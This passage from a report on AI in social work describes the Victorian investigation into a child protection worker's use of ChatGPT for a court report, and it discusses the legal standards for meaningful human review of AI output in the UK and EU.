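The Turing interviews suggest that practitioners can use a tool and still do their own thinking. One social worker with ADHD and dyslexia talked to Magic Notes for about 20 minutes after a visit, explaining what the person had said and how the social worker interpreted it, and the tool arranged this into an assessment. In another case the tool had started to do the reasoning, and the interviewee was uneasy because a summary was "almost making professional judgements" about things that had not come up in the conversation.

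Much of the writing in social work also involves little thought. The Department for Education set up the National Workload Action Group to find ways to cut unnecessary work so that social workers could concentrate on what was necessary, and the group produced *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*. Copying a date of birth into a third form is clearly unnecessary, but explaining why a grandmother can or cannot protect a baby is the core of the assessment, even though a time study would record both as paperwork. A sensible compromise would be for the tool to fill in the factual sections and the social worker to write or dictate the analysis.

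Researchers could test, without putting anyone at risk, whether writing an analysis helps social workers understand a case. They could show social workers a filmed home visit and randomly assign half to write the analysis and half to edit an AI draft. A week later, they would give everyone a new fact, for example that the mother has a key to the grandmother's house, and ask them to explain whether it changes their view. If writing helps, those who wrote should be better at seeing why the key matters.

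### A court report in Victoria

The clearest documented failure involved a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), concerns a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences that did not involve the child. Child protection staff investigated within days, and the Children's Court made interim orders removing the child from the parents. In about September 2023, while the court still had to decide on the child's long-term protection, the worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for it.

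The report described how the father had used a doll belonging to the child for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also called violent sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct" and portrayed the adults as caring. These descriptions made the child appear safer at home than the facts suggested.

Nobody can reconstruct exactly how this happened, because the department's logs recorded who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed or what ChatGPT generated. OVIC concluded that the worker had entered details of the case and that ChatGPT had missed the context. This fits how a language model produces text. Descriptions of a family's strengths often mention suitable toys, so if the worker's notes included a doll, "age-appropriate toys" was a likely phrase to follow, even if the notes also described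 how the father had used it.

The worker said ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. They also said they removed names before using it and checked the results afterwards. OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names. Colleagues indicated that the worker had done so when demonstrating ChatGPT to them, and removing every name and putting it back would have taken much of the time ChatGPT saved. OVIC also doubted that the worker had checked the results, since the passage about the doll was still in the report.

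The team manager also reviewed the report and approved it. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the unusual language and the weak risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision by the department or the court.

That outcome is only partly reassuring. The child was already living away from the parents under the interim orders, and the report contradicted itself about something no reader would forget. If it had instead called the father "cooperative" after he had cancelled three visits, the rest of the report might not have contradicted this, and the lawyer might have had no reason to ask. The known cases are therefore likely to be the most obvious ones.

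### How far the problem went

The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The signs included elaborate wording, excessive praise, American spelling and sentences that made no sense. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same document, because the unit had wider practice problems and people could have written the poor passages themselves. The true number could be lower than 100, or higher if some staff had edited their drafts well.

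The reviewers thought that none of these documents affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the court report, and OVIC agreed after examining nine of them. But one of OVIC's examples shows how an error could instead overstate the risk and harm the parents. It describes a filthy family home with empty pizza boxes, mildew on the walls and overflowing "trash cans", an American term. The worker may have seen all of this, or may have typed only that the house was dirty and let ChatGPT supply the rest. A judge would have no way to tell which had happened.

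Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for at least three or four months. The department had no specific rules about such tools at the time. Its guidance, issued in October 2023, told staff not to use them for child protection queries, but also told them to carry out their own risk assessments. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department asked them by email for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied.

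OVIC decided that guidance alone could not control the risk, and found that the department had seriously breached its duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. In September 2024 it ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools for work. The department also had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. Over the same period it had to look out for new tools to block and prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The instruction to staff had no end date. OVIC was willing to relax the blocks earlier if the department had very strong evidence that its other controls were adequate.

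The department accepted that it had breached its duties but called the case an isolated incident. It also said the investigation had not found staff generating content for sensitive work, but OVIC disputed this.

Blocking AI websites on work computers stops staff from openly using a tool on the department's own equipment while nobody can see what they enter. It cannot stop them from using a phone, and OVIC exempted AI features built into common search engines. Buying an approved tool can also end this unmonitored use on work computers, and a contract can keep the data out of the supplier's training. Neither measure makes the text accurate, and the department acknowledged that unchecked output from even a secure, approved tool is a significant risk. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) now covers tools that organisations provide to their staff,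 replacing a 2023 statement that dealt only with Copilot.

### What the law expects of a human reviewer

The team manager had reviewed the Victorian report before it reached the court, so requiring someone to review AI output would not have been enough. It is more useful to ask what the reviewer has to do.

The Department for Education and the health department published guidance on AI in social care in England on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. It is mainly for councils but includes a short guide for practitioners. According to the government's press release, it sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said at its launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. The social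 workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed had taken on that responsibility themselves.

Data protection law gives people extra rights when a significant decision about them is solely automated, including the right to contest it and to have a person intervene. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision in the UK counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A manager who approves every draft without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved, but it is less clear how much reading would be enough.

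The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency had not formally made a decision and the lender could not explain the score. The ruling does not bind English courts because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

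The case was about a number, and nobody can be sure how courts would apply it to a paragraph of text. The situations would be closely comparable if a model wrote "not eligible" and managers refused care nearly every time it did. The comparison is weaker for a summary that states no conclusion, even if leaving out a woman's pain decides the result just as surely.

Frequent agreement with a tool is also poor evidence that nobody is checking it. Suppose a tool is right about 95 of 100 applicants. A careful manager who catches three of the five errors and never overturns a right answer agrees with the tool 97 times, while a manager who approves everything agrees 100 times. A court could hardly distinguish the two managers from those totals, so a council that wants to prove its review is meaningful should record what managers checked and what they changed.

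The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include evaluating eligibility for essential public services, but the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. A supplier might argue that a transcription tool is exempt, even though its summary can affect the eligibility decision.

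These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as eligibility for public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will not apply to an English council, but a British supplier that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to comply.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial of flawed advice, doctors trained in AI still scored much lower when the advice contained errors. A supplier could test its own design more directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.
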